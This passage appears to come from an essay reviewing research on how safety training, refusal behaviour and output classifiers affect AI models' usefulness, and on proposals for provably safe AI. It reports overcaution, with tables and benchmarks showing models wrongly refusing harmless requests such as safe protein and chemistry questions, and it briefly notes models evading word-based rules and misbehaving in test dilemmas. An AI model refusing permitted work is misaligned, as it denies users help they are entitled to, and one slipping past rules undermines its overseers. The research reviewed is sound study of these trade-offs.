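Rewriting recovered about three-quarters of the accuracy lost to DirectRefusal but a fifth of the accuracy lost to STAR-1, so unfamiliar text is probably only part of the cause. Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse effectively. It could apparently already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, in which case larger datasets may reduce accuracy unnecessarily.

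*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) limits the loss of reasoning ability from safety training by freezing the original weights and training only a small correction to them. The resulting models were about as safe as fully retrained ones, and their scores on maths, science and programming tests stayed close to those of the original models.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, train on safety and reasoning problems together and use projection to stop one from undoing the other. Let s be the gradient of the safety loss and r the gradient of the reasoning loss. If s·r is negative, a step that improves safety makes reasoning worse, so the method replaces s with

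s − (s·r / ‖r‖²)·r

A projection layer uses the same formula for a single linear limit, but applies it to an output instead of a training step. If r = (1, 0) and s = (−2, 3), then s·r = −2 and the corrected gradient is (0, 3). The step keeps the part of the safety gradient that doesn't conflict with reasoning. The protection for reasoning is exact only for very small steps.

With this method, a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model averaged 64.8 per cent on general tests, compared with 65.5 before safety training, and a 14-billion-weight model gained half a point. The claim in *SAVeR²* that projection effectively eliminates the tax is too strong, because the smaller model's score on one programming test fell from 39.8 to 33.7 per cent. Removing the projection lowered the scores on that test and a maths test by only 1 to 2.5 points, so other factors must explain most of the gap between these results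 and the large losses above. The choice of model seems to be one of them. STAR-1 lowered the score of Xie and colleagues' model by 17 points and the score of this one by 4, although the tests were not the same.

### Wrongful refusals

A model can keep its reasoning ability and still become less useful by refusing harmless requests. Sun and colleagues tested this with prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program. The table compares several kinds of safety training.

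| Safety training | Harmless prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 51.7% |
| SafeChain | 2.0% | 59.3% |
| STAR-1 | 35.0% | 94.3% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 64.7% | 97.1% |
| SAVeR², no harmless prompts in training | 47.7% | 99.0% |
| SAVeR², with harmless prompts | 22.3% | 96.1% |

Adding harmless prompts to the training more than halved wrongful refusals and reduced safety by only 3 points. The model still refused almost five times as many harmless prompts as before safety training. These prompts are deliberately confusing, so the rates would be much lower in ordinary use.

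Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six commercial models on ten public prompt collections and found that they scored close to the maximum on the classic tests of wrongful refusal. Jordan also took 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, and rewrote them as requests for explanations of the same topics. The models consistently answered 263 of the rewritten requests, so refusal in those cases depended on what the answer could be used for and not just on its subject.

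Biology remains harder. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of protein-design prompts. Each set applies the same task to three targets: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, and a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. Across nineteen models, refusal rates on these prompts ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent.

A model can have a high refusal rate and still refuse the wrong prompts, so Weidener and colleagues also used Youden's J, which here is the share of the riskiest prompts refused minus the share of harmless ones refused. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but ranked seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 per cent lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the riskiest prompts. Nearly all refusals from Anthropic's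 models carried the same policy code, which suggests that they came from the company's service and not from each model's own reasoning about the prompt.

*BioFirewall* (2026) tested three Claude models on screening biological sequences for danger. Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 83 per cent of toxins and 38 per cent of harmless sequences, while Opus 4.8 refused 76 per cent and 7 per cent. The difference on toxins is within the margin of error, so most of Sonnet 5's wrongful refusals seem avoidable. Haiku 4.5 engaged with every sequence and rejected only one, which was harmless but had invalid codes. It had almost no wrongful refusals because it let everything else through, including every toxin.

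### What output classifiers add

Companies also use classifiers, separate models that read requests and answers and block harmful ones. A classifier doesn't change the main model's weights, so it can't damage that model's reasoning, but it takes extra computation and sometimes blocks harmless answers. The system in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) added 23.7 per cent to the computation needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate for real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points.

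Experts are affected much more than that small average suggests. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26 per cent of those from GPQA, a graduate-level test. Larger classifiers usually made fewer such mistakes at the same level of protection. Many of the mistakes therefore come from the classifiers' limited ability in chemistry rather than from the rule they enforce.

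*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) limits the computation spent on checking in much the way Gooen suggests for safety measures in general. A classifier that needs little computation reads every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. Suppose the first check adds 1 per cent to the computation for an answer, the second adds 50 per cent, and the first flags 2 per cent of exchanges. The average addition is then 1 + 0.02 × 50 = 2 per cent. The actual system used a fortieth of the computation of a single classifier that read every exchange in full, and it refused 0.05 per cent of real traffic.

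This is good evidence that developers can concentrate the tax when the danger is a recognisable kind of conversation, but weaker evidence for the wider proposal. In the discussion of *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that companies already check every prompt. Gooen replied that existing classifiers mainly block directly hazardous questions, such as how to build a bomb, whereas the proposal also covers ordinary but high-stakes work, such as changes to a critical database.

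### How far learned rules carry over

Trained models and classifiers both learn a rule from examples, so the rule may fail in situations unlike those examples. Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this in older Claude models with fictional dilemmas. Training on similar dilemmas improved the models' scores on the test but not their behaviour in separate audits. The physics-informed networks that satisfied an equation only at their training points failed in a similar way.

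Teaching the models to advise people about ethical dilemmas worked better. It reduced their own misbehaviour on the test almost to zero, even though giving advice differs from facing the dilemma oneself. Stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic explains how Claude should behave and why.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey gives a less encouraging account from the same company, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only a narrow range of contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues showed only that some kinds of training carry over further than others. Neither account gives an upper limit on how often a trained model will break its rules in a new situation.

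### Proposals for guaranteed safety

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want AI systems to come with such a limit, backed by proof. They describe a family of designs with three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right

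In the earlier example of a car approaching a wall, the world model describes how quickly the brakes slow the car, and the specification forbids the car from ever touching the wall. The verifier has to prove that the car's stopping distance never exceeds its distance from the wall. This proof covers every situation in the world model, including those the car has never encountered.

The main objection to hard-coded safety constraints is that nobody knows how to specify harm formally. A projection layer requires a formula for the violation, and constrained decoding requires a grammar that determines which tokens may come next, but "do no harm" has no known translation into either. Harm often depends on facts outside the text. For example, the same explanation of how a pesticide affects the body could help a doctor or a poisoner, and a rule based only on the explanation cannot allow one use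 and forbid the other.

Developers could use a measurable proxy for harm, such as a classifier's score, and block every answer that scores above 0.5. Software can enforce that limit perfectly, but doing so does not guarantee that harmful answers are blocked. A dangerous answer that scored 0.4 would pass, and answers to harmless chemistry questions that the classifier misjudged would be blocked every time. Rules about particular words are no better, since models in the film-review test expressed the forbidden answers in permitted words.

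Dalrymple and colleagues accept that specifications are hard to write, but argue that a useful one doesn't have to capture everything people value. It can cover a single application and err on the side of caution, forbidding some safe actions to exclude dangerous ones. AI could also help to write specifications and world models for people to check. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, account for uncertainty about the world by considering many plausible theories of it. Their system, which would still need a definition of harm, would block an action if harm was too likely under a cautious but plausible theory.

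The reply is convincing for machines with a narrow job. Engineers can state the limits of a power grid or a robot arm exactly, and the hard constraints described earlier enforced such limits. It is less convincing for a general assistant, whose designers would have to anticipate every way an answer could contribute to harm. A cautious specification also forbids a larger number of useful actions. Proofs depend on the world model as well, so a proof about a car's brakes fails on an icy road if the model assumes a dry one.

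Exact rules can still restrict a general assistant's actions. Without needing a definition of harm, software can check that an AI agent never transfers more than $10,000 or releases a program without a person's signature. These rules limit the damage an agent can do directly, but they don't guarantee that its advice is safe.
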